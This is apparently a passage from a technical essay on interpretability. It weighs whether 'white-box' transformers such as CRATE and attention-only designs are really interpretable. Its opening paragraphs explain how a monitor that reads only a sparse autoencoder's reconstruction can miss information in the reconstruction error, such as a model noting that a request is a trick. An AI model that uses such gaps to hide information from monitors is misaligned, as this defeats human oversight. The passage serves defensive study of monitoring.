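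A monitor that reads only an autoencoder's reconstruction of a representation can miss information that the model can use. Suppose the reconstruction keeps 90% of the representation's squared length. The leftover is then about 32% as long as the whole representation. If the model represents "this request is a trick" in a direction that the autoencoder lacks, that information can lie entirely in the leftover. The reconstruction would then be the same with or without it, so the monitor could not detect it, but the model's later layers receive the full representation and can act on the information.

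This is most likely with unusual inputs, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike the training data often leave a larger reconstruction error. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second autoencoder on the first one's errors to recover features of specialised domains that the first missed. Part of the reconstruction error can therefore be ordinary content that was too rare in the first autoencoder's training data. A safer monitor would read the whole representation and treat an unusually large reconstruction error as a warning.

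Even if Theorem 1 described real models exactly, it wouldn't justify discarding the noise, because later layers could still read it.

### What "white-box" means

Wang and colleagues describe their goal as a "fully interpretable" transformer, and the earlier papers call CRATE a white-box network. "White-box" refers to the known form of each layer, which projects tokens onto subspaces, compares them, averages them and adds the result. The formula for an ordinary transformer layer is equally well known, so what the derivation adds is an account of the formula's purpose. It is less certain that a layer serves that purpose once the bases are learned in training and the designers replace parts of the derived operator to improve accuracy.

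Training also doesn't label the bases it finds. In the attention-only transformer, even the individual columns of a basis have no fixed meaning. If $R$ is any rotation within the subspace, replacing $U_k$ with $U_k R$ gives the same attention output, because

$$(U_k R)(U_k R)^\top = U_k R R^\top U_k^\top = U_k U_k^\top .$$

A researcher has to look for structure inside a 64-dimensional subspace, such as weekdays arranged in a circle, rather than interpret it one column at a time. CRATE's sparsifying step favours particular axes, but the attention-only transformer doesn't have this step.

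We can also know the form of a network's layers without knowing how it solves a task. Wang and colleagues trained attention-only networks to fit a linear function to examples in a prompt. We know the formula for every layer, but not whether the network improves an estimate step by step, solves the equations more directly, or does something else. To find out, researchers would have to study the trained weights and intervene on the representations, as they do with any other transformer.

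Proponents can reply that the structure still makes this work easier. Wang and colleagues report that each head of their image model captures similar meanings across different images. If that holds generally, a label that researchers give a head after studying a few images would remain valid on others. But their evidence is attention maps from a few selected heads, and they don't compare these with the heads of an ordinary transformer.

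Work by Dalili and Mahdavi gives some support to the general idea that imposed structure helps. They found that grouping an autoencoder's directions made it easier to tell which member of a family a token was, although the groups were harder to describe. However, they imposed this structure on the autoencoder used to read the model, and the model itself is an ordinary transformer.

In a fairer test of the attention-only design, people would label its heads using one set of images and then predict where those heads attend in another. They would do the same for an ordinary transformer of similar accuracy, without knowing which network is which. If their predictions were better for the attention-only network, the design would be easier to interpret, even if ordinary transformers don't denoise at all.
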